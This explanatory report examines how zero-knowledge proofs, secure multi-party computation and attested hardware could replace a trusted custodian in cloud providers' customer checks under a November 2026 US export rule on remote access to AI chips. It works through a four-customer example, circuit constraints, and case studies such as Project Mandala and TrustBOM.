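# Cryptographic Alternatives to a Trusted Third Party in Cloud Customer Compliance Checks

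## Cloud customer checks and the work of a trusted third party

Cloud providers rent computing power to companies that do not own enough hardware. Some of that power comes from the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Because the same chips can be used for weapons research or cyber operations, governments want to know who rents them. In a customer check, a provider establishes who its customer is, who owns that customer and, sometimes, what the customer does with the machines. The check requires documents that companies prefer to keep private, such as shareholder registers, financing agreements and records of how much computing power they use.

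One answer is a trusted third party, or custodian, an institution that receives confidential files from all sides, checks them and passes on only the conclusion. Audit firms do comparable work in finance. But a custodian holds everyone's files, so one break-in or bribed employee can expose them all. Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have looked for ways to reach the same conclusion without such an institution. Zero-knowledge proofs, secure multi-party computation and attested hardware might work here. How much of the custodian's work they can take over depends on what that work is, and in the United States an export control rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now determines much of it.

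### The rule of November 2026

For years, US export controls covered advanced chips but not remote access to them, so a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in a data centre outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Some companies made a business of selling this access. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to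 large Chinese technology companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and is opened to public comment afterwards. It adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places. Country Group D:5 includes China. It has more than 20 members, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The bureau will decide licence applications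 case by case.

The obligation continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre later begins to serve such companies on that scale, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, then needs a licence. Data centres that served them before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A provider therefore has to know who its customers are before it buys chips and for as long as it runs the chips.

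The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, widely used for AI training since 2023, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second on dense matrices, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16, or 15,824. About 758 of these chips would reach the threshold. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports an older White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP is roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which is consistent at about 15,800 TPP each. Newer chips have higher TPPs, so fewer of them are needed to reach the threshold.

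The official instructions for licence applications, in the copy that CustomsMobile carried in August 2026, tell applicants to calculate the TPP of a whole installation by adding up the TPP of every integrated circuit. TPP is a rate, like horsepower. It measures how much hardware a customer can access at one time, not how many hours the customer runs it.

Spreading such customers over several buildings does not help an operator stay below the threshold if the buildings are linked. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning facilities on a common network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that each give 7 million TPP to companies from listed countries stay below the threshold if they are separate, but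 their combined 14 million counts if they are linked. The firm suggests that operators of several sites consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest. A provider that does this will eventually have to show someone how its network is connected.

The nationality test applies to the customer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership. A company registered in Dublin, with its offices there, falls under the rule if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates that this test has applied to chip sales since 17 November 2023, wherever the buyer has its offices. The bureau's earlier regulatory wording gives the example of a cloud provider with headquarters in China that operates abroad. The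 November rule extends the test from the company that buys the chips to the companies that rent them.

Data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must also perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, covering any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in listed countries. This inquiry is wider than the licence test requires. For example, a minority investor in Shanghai does not place a customer's ultimate parent in China, but the provider must still look for such investors. The provider will therefore hold much more information than it needs for the licence test, and customers will probably be most protective of this extra information.

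Under the "knowledge" standard in US export law, a provider gains no protection by not asking questions. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities may infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

The licence requirement has one exception based on use. It does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show visitors, because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not regard them as the same threat to national security. To apply the exception, a provider has to find out what the customer is computing, and company registers and invoices do not show this.

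The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. No licence is needed if the company receiving the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files the necessary reports. A provider in Singapore may therefore have to prove both that its own parent is American and that its customers' parents are not Chinese.

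### One data centre with four customers

Consider an invented data centre with four customers. The numbers of chips in the table assume that all of them are H100s.

| Customer | TPP | H100 chips, about | Headquarters of ultimate parent | Claimed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 million | 392 | listed country | general |
| B | 4.1 million | 259 | listed country | general |
| C | 9.0 million | 569 | apparently elsewhere | general |
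| D | 3.0 million | 190 | listed country | recommender system |

Whether this data centre needs a licence depends on whether the threshold applies to a single entity or to several companies combined, which the bureau's explanation leaves open. In the preamble to the rule, the bureau refers to access for "an entity" in one sentence and to volumes of compute for "companies" in the next. Wiley Rein uses the singular when paraphrasing the threshold, while Morrison Foerster uses the plural. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the mechanics of aggregation among the key issues on which industry should consider commenting before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

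If the threshold applies to each customer separately, no customer in the table reaches it. The data centre would need no licence even if C had a Chinese parent and D had lied about its business. If the threshold applies to all such customers together, A and B total 10.3 million, leaving room for 1.7 million more, or about 107 chips. If D's recommender system turns out to be something else, the total rises to 13.3 million. If C's real parent is in a listed country, the total rises to 19.3 million, and if both are true, to 22.3 million.

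Each reading has an argument for it. Counting customer by customer fits the bureau's stated concern, the training of advanced models, because two unrelated companies with 6 million TPP each cannot train a larger model than one of them could alone. But a strict count by customer would let a Chinese group rent 11 million TPP through each of three subsidiaries, and it is hard to believe that the bureau meant to permit that. A cautious provider will use the sum until the bureau clarifies the matter. The example also uses the sum from here on, which is the harder case for confidentiality because it requires figures from several customers at once.

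A machine can evaluate a legal obligation only in the form of a compliance statement, an exact yes-or-no condition that stands for the obligation. For the data centre it might read:

t_A·L_A·(1 − R_A) + t_B·L_B·(1 − R_B) + t_C·L_C·(1 − R_C) + t_D·L_D·(1 − R_D) ≤ 12,000,000

Here t is the customer's TPP. L equals 1 if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country and 0 if not. R equals 1 if the customer runs only an exempt recommender system and 0 if not, assuming that exempt computing power is not counted. With the values in the table, the left side is 6.2 + 4.1 + 0 + 0 = 10.3 million and the statement is true. The arithmetic is simple, but L_C and R_D are harder to establish because each represents a fact outside the data centre that somebody may have an interest in misstating.

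### What a custodian does

The idea that cloud providers should screen their customers is a few years older than the rule. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government adopt a practice from banking, where institutions must verify whom they serve. Providers would check customers above a threshold of computing power, keep records and report high-risk cases. Egan and Heim argued that rented access can be controlled more precisely than chip sales, because a provider can limit the quantity and cut a customer off at any time. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues went further in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) and gave providers four roles in AI regulation, as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. They also pointed out that providers can often use information they already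 have to tell what type of workload a customer runs and how much computing power it has consumed.

Both remain proposals as general schemes. An executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers report foreign customers who train very large models, with an initial threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November rule puts a narrower idea into force, attaching the duty to chip exports and covering only customers from listed countries. Its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is low by comparison, since hardware at that level would need to run nonstop at its theoretical 16-bit peak for more than four years to perform 10^26 operations.

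Under the rule the provider does its own checking. But the provider's conclusion has to convince others, above all the bureau and the exporter who wants to sell it the next batch of chips, and these have the choice of taking its word or reading its files. A custodian gives them a third option. The work would consist of six jobs:

1. Collect the files: ownership documents from the customers, rental records and network plans from the provider.
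2. Authenticate them, for instance by comparing a customer's list of shareholders with the official company register.
3. Apply the rule to the facts, including those facts that call for judgment.
4. Report the result, and only the result, to the bureau and the chip exporter.
5. Keep records of what it received and how it decided.
6. Answer later questions, when an investigator or a court wants to know why it passed a customer that should have failed.

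In the example, the custodian would trace C's ownership to its ultimate owners, ask D for evidence of what its machines compute, add up the figures and send the bureau a one-word answer. Only the addition is clearly a mathematical task. Somebody has to check a document against outside facts to authenticate it, and somebody has to keep it to answer questions two years later, which is hard to reconcile with the wish that nobody hold the files.

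Outside checkers already have a small role in the export system. The conditions for certain chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, require a third-party testing laboratory to review the shipments. But they leave the checking of customers to the final recipient in China, which must screen against unauthorised remote access.

### Who may see the files and who may lie

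Doing without a custodian can mean two things. The stronger aim is that nobody sees the customer's files. Customer C would convince the provider that its parent is headquartered outside the listed countries without naming the parent, and the provider would pass on an assurance about a company whose owners it does not know. The weaker aim is that only the provider sees the files. C would show them to the provider, as the due diligence duty more or less assumes, and the provider would then convince the bureau and the chip exporter without showing them any of the files.

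The weaker aim gives up less than it might seem, because a provider must already know how many chips each customer rents in order to send the bill, and it signs a contract with a named company. The strong aim would mainly add secrecy about the ownership chain and the work itself. That secrecy matters a great deal to some customers. Several of the largest cloud providers develop their own AI models, and a start-up that competes with them may not want its provider to know who finances it. The strong aim also raises a legal doubt, because a provider with a duty to investigate may not be able to fulfil that duty by accepting a proof whose contents it cannot inspect.

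A design that protects only the customers' documents solves part of the problem, because the provider and the bureau may also have information to protect. The provider would like to keep its customer list and total capacity secret from rivals and from the chip company it negotiates prices with. The bureau may have information that it will not share with any provider, such as a list of suspected front companies.

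Each party has its own reasons to lie. C might present a holding company in a friendly country as its ultimate parent when the real one is higher in the ownership chain. D might run a recommender system on a tenth of its chips and train a language model on the rest. The provider earns rent from all four customers and loses some of it if the total passes 12 million, so it has a motive to understate A's share or to describe two linked sites as separate. The bureau is unlikely to forge anything, but it may want to learn more than the yes or no it is entitled to. A custodian, if there is one, can sell what it knows or favour the provider that pays its fees.

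Collusion is worse than any of these alone. A check on C's ownership normally assumes that C and the provider have opposed interests, so the provider has reason to doubt what C claims. When both want the contract, the provider loses that reason. In the Megaspeed case, the company that operated the data centres had built its business on selling to Chinese customers, so nobody inside the transaction had a commercial reason to look hard at who the customers were. A custodian with its own access to company registers might still detect a false parent company, but a method that only processes what the provider and the customer have agreed to put in will not.

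### The incorruptible third party as a standard

Cryptographers can state precisely what it would mean to replace the custodian. This work began with Andrew Yao's *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing their wealth to each other. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson generalised the result in *How to Play Any Mental Game* (1987). They proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that participants can exchange messages to compute anything a trusted party could compute from their secrets, as long as a majority of them are honest.

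Later authors turned the comparison with a trusted party into the usual definition of security. It sets two situations side by side. In the ideal one, every participant i hands a secret input x_i to an incorruptible third party, which computes an agreed function f(x_1, …, x_n), gives the answer to those entitled to it and forgets the rest. In the real one there is no such party and the participants run a protocol π. The protocol is secure if for every attacker 𝒜 on the real protocol there is an attacker 𝒮 in the ideal situation, the simulator, such that

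REAL(π, 𝒜, x) ≈ IDEAL(f, 𝒮, x)

Each side of the equation stands for everything the attacker sees together with everything the honest participants receive, and the sign ≈ means that no efficient procedure can tell the two sides apart. An attacker in the ideal situation can only choose the inputs of the participants it controls and read their outputs. If the equation holds, an attacker on the real protocol can do no more than that.

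This standard is demanding, but it leaves two gaps for customer checks. First, the incorruptible party accepts its inputs as true. If C submits a false parent, the ideal computation returns a false "yes", and so does a protocol that imitates it perfectly. Second, the definition permits whatever can be inferred from the answer itself. If A and B learned their combined total of 10.3 million, A could subtract its own 6.2 million to get B's figure. A yes or no is safer, but repeated checks can still reveal that figure. If A could rerun the check while adding chips, it would see the answer change just above 7.9 million and conclude that B rents 4.1 million. Someone has to decide what f returns, to whom and how often, because a secure protocol will implement even a bad choice.

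A zero-knowledge proof lets a party that holds data convince another that a statement about the data is true while revealing nothing else about them. Such a proof suits the weaker aim. The provider, which has all four customers' files, first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the hidden table so that nobody can change it later. It then proves that the entries satisfy the compliance statement. The bureau learns that the total is at most 12 million, but not that A exists. The proof's soundness protects the bureau, because it gives a cheating provider only a negligible chance of getting a false statement about the committed table accepted. It does not guarantee that the table matches the actual machines and owners.

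Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is for cases in which no single party has, or should have, all the data. Suppose a second provider operates a site linked to the first, with 2.5 million TPP for another company whose parent is in a listed country. Together the sites total 12.8 million, which is over the threshold, but neither provider can tell this from its own records and neither wants to show the other its customers. In an MPC protocol, they exchange scrambled pieces of their figures and learn only the joint answer. The bureau could also take part, using its secret list of front companies as an input. The guarantee depends on how many participants collude, which is a problem when both providers benefit from the answer "yes".

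Of these tools, attested hardware comes closest to doing the job of a custodian. It uses an enclave, an isolated area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The customers and the provider send it encrypted files, an ordinary program inside applies the rule, and only the result comes out. Using a key stored inside it, the chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code in the enclave, so the bureau can confirm remotely that the agreed program ran. Because the program is ordinary software, it can handle long documents and complicated rules more easily than the other tools can. However, everyone must trust the company that designed the chip and the people who have physical access to it. In a provider's own data centre, those people work for one of the parties under examination.

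## Proving compliance with zero-knowledge proofs

The provider in the four-customer example can use a zero-knowledge proof to show the Bureau of Industry and Security that its total stays within 12 million TPP. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such proofs in 1985.

The provider acts as the prover and the bureau as the verifier. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) names three properties that their exchange must have. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. Since A and B together rent 10.3 million TPP, the provider can produce a proof that the bureau will accept. Soundness protects against cheating. If the figures in the provider's table add up to 13.3 million, the provider has only a negligible chance of finding an acceptable proof, whatever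 software it runs.

Cryptographers test for zero knowledge with the same kind of test they use for protocols that replace a trusted party. If a simulator that has never seen the customer files can produce a transcript that nobody can distinguish from a real one, the real transcript contains no usable information about the files.

Most practical systems are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Cryptographers call these systems arguments, but Balan and colleagues call them "zero-knowledge proofs" too, as is common.

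### Committing to the customer table

The commitment the provider publishes first has to be binding, so that the provider cannot change the data later, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the data. The usual tool is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into a 256-bit string. Nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same string.

For each customer, the provider writes one row with the customer's name, the countries where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, its TPP, a 1 or 0 for the recommender exemption, and a long random number. Without the random number, the bureau could guess a row, hash the guess and see whether the result matches. The provider then hashes each row and combines the results in pairs:

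h_AB = H(H(row A), H(row B))

h_CD = H(H(row C), H(row D))

root = H(h_AB, h_CD)

This structure is a hash tree, or Merkle tree. The provider publishes only the 32-byte root. If the provider later changed a single digit of B's TPP, the table would no longer produce the same root. The tree also lets the provider reveal one row without the others. To show an investigator B's row, the provider hands over that row, H(row A) and h_CD, and the investigator recalculates the root.

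The proof must also show that the provider knows the rows behind the root. There are far more possible tables than 256-bit strings, so a table with a low total and the same root almost certainly exists, and proving only that it exists would be worthless. But nobody can find such a table. A proof of knowledge therefore ties the provider to the table it hashed, though it does not show that the table's rows are true and complete.

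### Turning the rule into a circuit

A proof system needs the compliance statement expressed as a circuit, which is a set of arithmetic constraints. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, write this as C(x, w) = y. The circuit C takes public inputs x and a secret input w, called the witness. The prover shows that it knows a w for which the output y is "true". For the data centre, x contains the root, the limit of 12,000,000 and the list of countries, while w contains the four rows.

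The constraints consist of additions and multiplications in a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Results wrap around like the hours on a clock, so adding 1 to p − 1 gives 0. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a system for proving what a language model has computed, uses the prime 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, or 2,130,706,433, which will also do for the example. For each customer i, the circuit contains these constraints:

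L_i·(1 − L_i) = 0

R_i·(1 − R_i) = 0

c_i = t_i·L_i·(1 − R_i)

The constraints on L and R allow only the values 0 and 1. The TPP that counts towards the threshold is c. Further constraints recalculate the hash tree from the rows and require its root to equal the published one.

Comparing the total with the limit takes more work, because in a field that wraps around, no number is really larger or smaller than another. The provider therefore calculates how much room is left,

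d = 12,000,000 − (c_A + c_B + c_C + c_D)

and proves that d lies in a fixed non-negative range. A range of 24 binary digits is enough, since 2^24 is 16,777,216. The provider supplies secret digits b_0 to b_23 and the circuit requires:

b_j·(1 − b_j) = 0 for every j

d = b_0 + 2·b_1 + 4·b_2 + … + 2^23·b_23

A and B total 10.3 million, so d is 1,700,000, which fits in 24 binary digits. If D had no exemption, the total would be 13.3 million and d would be −1,300,000, which equals 2,129,406,433 in this field. That number needs 31 binary digits, so no choice of 24 digits satisfies the circuit.

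Every TPP needs its own range check, because checking d alone would let the provider prove a false statement. Suppose that the total is 13.3 million and the provider adds a row for an invented fifth customer from a listed country, with a TPP of 2,129,406,433. In the field this equals −1.3 million, so the sum drops to exactly 12 million, d becomes 0, and the bureau accepts the proof. The constraints on L and R prevent a similar trick. In the field, 1,065,353,217 behaves like one half, because doubling it gives p + 1, which wraps around to 1. If the provider could enter this number as A's L, A would count for 3.1 million TPP instead of 6.2 million.

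Even values in the right range can add up to more than p. With this prime and 24 digits for each TPP, 126 rows are safe but 127 are not. Solberg points out that if a constraint holds in the field but not for whole numbers, a prover can change the computation and still pass, so each constraint needs bounds that keep both sides below p. A real data centre may have American customers with more than 16.8 million TPP, and its circuit would need wider ranges and a larger prime. Several older systems use primes of about 255 bits, which are too large for any realistic sum to wrap around. But a provider could still enter a disguised negative number in these systems, so the check on each TPP is still necessary.

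### Proving that something is not on a list

The rows contain countries, so the circuit has to derive L from the public list. Give every country a number. Let k_1 to k_m be the numbers of the listed countries and z the number of the country in the row. The circuit calculates

P = (z − k_1)·(z − k_2)·…·(z − k_m)

which is 0 if z is on the list and some other number if it is not. The provider supplies an extra value v, and the circuit requires:

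L = 1 − P·v

P·L = 0

If the parent company is in Shenzhen, P is 0, so L must be 1 whatever v the provider chooses. If it is in Dublin, P is not 0, so L must be 0, and the provider can satisfy the other equation by setting v to the inverse of P. The circuit repeats the test for the customer's own headquarters and counts the customer if either country is on the list. With just over 20 listed countries, the arithmetic for four customers takes a few hundred constraints in total.

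One multiplication per entry takes a lot of computation when a list has many thousands of entries or is secret. *TrustBOM* (Nguyen, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse Merkle tree to prove that certain components are absent from a company's secret list of software components. A provider could use the same method to prove that none of its customers is on a sanctions list.

The tree has 2^256 leaves, one for every possible SHA-256 result. To enter a name, the list's owner hashes it and sets the leaf with that number to 1. All other leaves stay at 0. The full tree is too large to store, but almost all of it is empty, and empty branches at the same level have the same hash, so the owner calculates each of these hashes only once. To prove that a name is absent, the prover shows that the leaf at the position given by the name's hash contains 0, and that hashing upwards from it through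 256 levels gives the published root. Doing this inside a zero-knowledge proof hides the neighbouring branches, which would otherwise give hints about what else is on the list.

### Producing and checking the proof

The provider now fills in every value in the circuit, including the binary digits and the intermediate steps of the hashes. It encodes these values as polynomials, curves that pass through the values at agreed points. If all the constraints hold, certain combinations of the polynomials are zero at every agreed point. The provider commits to the polynomials, and the verifier asks for their values at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree n can agree at no more than n points, so a provider that has cheated on any value in the circuit will almost certainly fail the check.

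The chance that a false proof passes depends on the size of the field. With polynomials of degree 1,000 and a 31-bit prime, about one false proof in two million would pass, and a provider could make that many attempts in private. Solberg therefore draws the random points from larger fields built on the same prime, with at least 2^124 elements, and calculates a soundness error of 2^−103. Even if each attempt took a single operation, the 1,410 chips in the example data centre, running at peak speed, would need about 230,000 years on average to produce a false proof that passes.

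In most systems the verifier does not have to take part in producing the proof. The provider obtains the random points by hashing everything it has committed to so far, a technique named after Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir. The result is a single file that the bureau and the chip exporter can each check at any time against the root, the limit and an identifier of the circuit. Some systems also need a trusted setup, which produces a secret that would let anyone who holds it forge proofs. *zk-X509* (2026) lists Groth16, PLONK, Bulletproofs and STARKs as designs that make different trade-offs between setup, proof size and checking time. According to Balan and colleagues, zero-knowledge proofs had no widely adopted standard in 2025, so a regulator would have to choose a system itself.

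To keep the table secret, the provider also has to mix random values into the polynomials. Some fast systems, including Sable, leave this out, and Solberg estimates that they would leak a secret language model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. A small table would leak much sooner, because each value such a system reveals is a weighted sum of the table's entries, with weights that the verifier knows. Four of these sums would be enough to calculate the TPP of all four customers. Product names can mislead, because people in the field use the term "zkVM", for zero-knowledge virtual machine, even for systems without zero knowledge (Wei, Ameer and colleagues, 2026, *Prezta*).

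### What the bureau still learns

The bureau learns the verdict and the version of the rule, including the version of the country list. It needs the version because a proof against last year's list would not show compliance with the current one. If the provider stops sending proofs, the bureau will suspect that the total has passed 12 million.

The proof may also reveal roughly how many customers there are. A circuit has a fixed number of rows, so one with four rows shows that there are at most four customers. The provider can avoid this by using 64 rows and filling the spare ones with zeros. The size of the proof can reveal similar information. In TrustBOM, it grows by roughly 0.1 MB for every item on the list of unwanted components. In *NanoZK* (2026), which proves the computations of language models in pieces, each piece has a proof of 3.2 to 3.7 KB whatever the model's dimensions, so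 the size reveals nothing about the model's design. If the provider publishes a new root whenever a customer arrives, everyone can see when that happens, so publishing on fixed dates would be safer.

Observers can combine a verdict with outside knowledge to infer private information. If a Chinese company announces that it rents 11 million TPP at this site, its competitors can infer from a valid proof that all the other companies that count towards the threshold together rent at most 1 million. *zkSBOM* (2026) describes the same problem for lists of software components. Public data show which components depend on which others, so an observer who learns that one is present can infer more of the list.

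### Which checks are cheap

The provider's check for four customers needs seven hashes and a few hundred constraints for the arithmetic. With a hash function designed for circuits, such as Poseidon, each hash takes a few hundred constraints, so the whole check would fit into a much smaller circuit than the one in *NanoZK*, which has 2^17 (131,072) rows and takes about 6.3 seconds to prove. The proof for the provider's check should take seconds at most to generate and occupy a few kilobytes.

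Writing circuits by hand requires expertise and is error-prone, so many developers use a zkVM instead, which *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) describes as a circuit that encodes an entire processor. They write the compliance statement as an ordinary program and compile it for that processor, although a compiler bug can cause the system to prove the wrong program. According to *Unaligned Incentives* (2025), the prover arranges the program's execution in a table with one row per clock cycle and shows that each row follows from the previous one under the processor's rules. Proving therefore takes more computation as the number of cycles increases.

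Wei and colleagues used a zkVM called RISC Zero to prove that a user may operate a piece of industrial equipment under an access policy. Most proofs took around 28 seconds to generate on a desktop computer, and checking one took tens of milliseconds. Most of the proving time went into verifying an RSA signature on the user's identity token rather than evaluating the policy. The researchers estimate that a specialised circuit for the signature would reduce the total to about 7 seconds. A customer check would also spend time verifying signatures if the facts about ownership came as signed documents. Careful programming also greatly reduced the proving time, which was about 20 minutes in the first version.

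Hashing is also slow in a zkVM. Nguyen and colleagues needed 2.4 seconds to prove that 2 components were absent from a list and 178.9 seconds for 200, on a graphics processor that rents for about $0.70 an hour. With 256 levels to hash per component, that is roughly 3.5 milliseconds per hash. Solberg reports 2.8 microseconds for a step of a different hash function, BLAKE3, in a dedicated circuit on a faster processor and without zero knowledge. The comparison is rough, but the hardware alone can't explain a gap of about a thousand times.

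Checking a proof is usually fast, but not always. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) describes proofs that a compiler correctly translated a C program. Checking took 48 to 69 seconds, and the largest proof was 114 MB.

Proofs about large machine-learning workloads require far more computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, takes 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Solberg's system handles a 32-billion-parameter model and a text of 4,096 tokens, or word fragments, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg describes, does provide zero knowledge. It handles a 400.7-billion-parameter model that uses 16.15 billion parameters for each token, and it proves about 111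 tokens per second in batches on one H100.

| What the proof covers | Proving | Proof size | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A circuit of 131,072 rows (*NanoZK*) | 6.3 s | 3.2–3.7 KB | – |
| An access policy and a signature (Wei and colleagues) | 28 s | – | tens of ms |
| 2 components absent from a list (Nguyen and colleagues) | 2.4 s | 0.28 MB | – |
| 200 components absent from a list (Nguyen and colleagues) | 178.9 s | 21.4 MB | – |
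| A run of Llama-2-7B with zkLLM (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*) | 388.3 s | 183 KB | 2.36 s |
| 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model, no zero knowledge (Solberg) | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |

The machines differ, so only large differences in the table mean much. The check on the customer table takes so little computation that the provider could run it every hour. Proving what customer D does with its 190 chips would take far more. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they cover. If the same ratio held for D's recommender system, producing proofs as fast as the system runs would require between 7,800 and 9,500 chips, several times as many as the whole data centre has.

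Proving claims about training is no easier. For models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) needs 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for proofs about a sample of 512 tokens. Committing to the model takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model.

*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a method that needs much less computation because it opens only the values along a path through the network. Its proofs take about 12 milliseconds to check, but they include the weights on that path, which D would presumably want to keep secret. In any case, the exemption depends on everything the machines are used for, and a proof that D ran a recommender system does not show that D ran nothing else.

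### Project Mandala

Central banks have tried these tools on real legal rules. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, carried out Project Mandala with the central banks of Australia, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore. *Project Mandala* (BIS, 2024) describes an experimental network in which each bank runs its own node and no intermediary collects the data. Banks complete their compliance checks before sending a cross-border payment and attach evidence of the checks to it, so the next bank does not have to repeat them.

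Each node has a rules engine and a proof engine. A bank enters the two countries, the type of transaction and the amount. The rules engine finds the rules that apply, querying the other bank's node or the central bank's if necessary, and draws up a checklist. The rules engine handles only rules that the project could express in numbers or categories, such as thresholds and sanctions lists, and it outputs either a yes or no or a notification. The proof engine then works through the checklist.

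One test case was a loan from a company in Singapore to a company in Malaysia. Companies in Malaysia need central bank approval once their foreign-currency borrowing from unrelated foreign lenders exceeds 100 million ringgit. In the other case, a South Korean company bought unlisted debt securities from an Australian company and paid part of the price by cancelling existing debts. South Korean rules on such deals impose different reporting duties above $5,000 and above $100,000.

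BIS (2024) announced that the system "automatically generates a compliance proof" once all the checks are complete. An appendix to the report shows that only one of the five types of check produced a zero-knowledge proof:

| Check | Who carried it out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public sanctions lists | sending bank | zero-knowledge proof |
| Receiving bank's private list | both banks, with MPC | bank's signature |
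| Malaysian borrowing limit | central bank alone, or with a bank through MPC | central bank's signature |
| South Korean capital flow thresholds | sending bank, on its own data | none |
| South Korean rule on offsetting debts | sending bank, on its own data | none |

A signature shows who vouches for a result, but not that the signer calculated it correctly. For the sanctions check, the sending bank used RISC Zero to prove its result and included a hash of the sanctions list so that the receiving bank could confirm which version was used. Proofs were slow in 2024. In the project's benchmark for SHA-256 hashing, they took 82 to 213 seconds on cloud machines with graphics processors and 18 to 30 seconds on machines with reconfigurable chips.

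The Malaysian limit is the closest parallel to the data centre's threshold, since both compare a sum with a fixed figure. Mandala had reason not to use a zero-knowledge proof for that limit, because the bank knew about the new loan and the central bank knew about the old ones, so neither could prove the sum alone. The provider can prove its sum alone because it has all four figures.

Mandala automated the application of rules, but banks still had to interpret the official rules and keep the rules and lists in their own nodes up to date. The project also left out identity checks, customer onboarding, beneficial ownership and enhanced due diligence, which are the checks that would reveal whether customer C has a Chinese parent. Mandala therefore tested the part of compliance that resembles the provider's addition and took the facts about the customers as given.

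In the joint announcement published by the Reserve Bank of Australia, *BIS and Central Bank Partners Demonstrate That Policy Compliance Can Be Embedded*, the bank's assistant governor Brad Jones called the approach promising but said its viability needed further work. A second phase started in November 2025 with the central banks of Australia, France, India, Kuwait, Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore. It is meant to measure the benefits, cover more kinds of transaction and find out whether other platforms could use the system. South Korea's central bank is not among the partners. BIS's project page, *Project Mandala*, last updated on 30 November 2025, lists the second phase's aims but no results.

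### TrustBOM

TrustBOM, from researchers in Berlin, is closer to the provider's situation because a company that holds all the data proves something about it to outsiders. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components. Buyers want to know that none of the components has known security flaws, but sellers hesitate to publish the list because it can reveal trade secrets and help attackers choose targets.

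When the seller builds a new release, its system turns the component list into a sparse Merkle tree and records the root on a public blockchain. A buyer can later send a list of unwanted components. The seller's system checks each one against the tree in RISC Zero and returns a proof with the root, a hash of the buyer's list, and a yes or no. The buyer checks that the root matches the one on the blockchain and that the hash matches its own list. The seller can use the same commitment to answer questions about flaws discovered later. Similarly, when the bureau adds a company to a sanctions list, a cloud provider could answer a query about that company without rebuilding its customer table.

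The same convenience also lets a buyer discover which components a seller uses, because the seller cannot prove the absence of a component that is present. At one or two seconds per question, a buyer could test 10,000 components individually in a few hours. The security analysis assumes that buyers do not try this. Nguyen and colleagues suggest limiting the number of requests, checking who makes them and adding delays, because response times can also leak information. The bureau would have to accept a similar limit on its questions to a cloud provider, or it could work out the provider's customer list by testing one name at a time.

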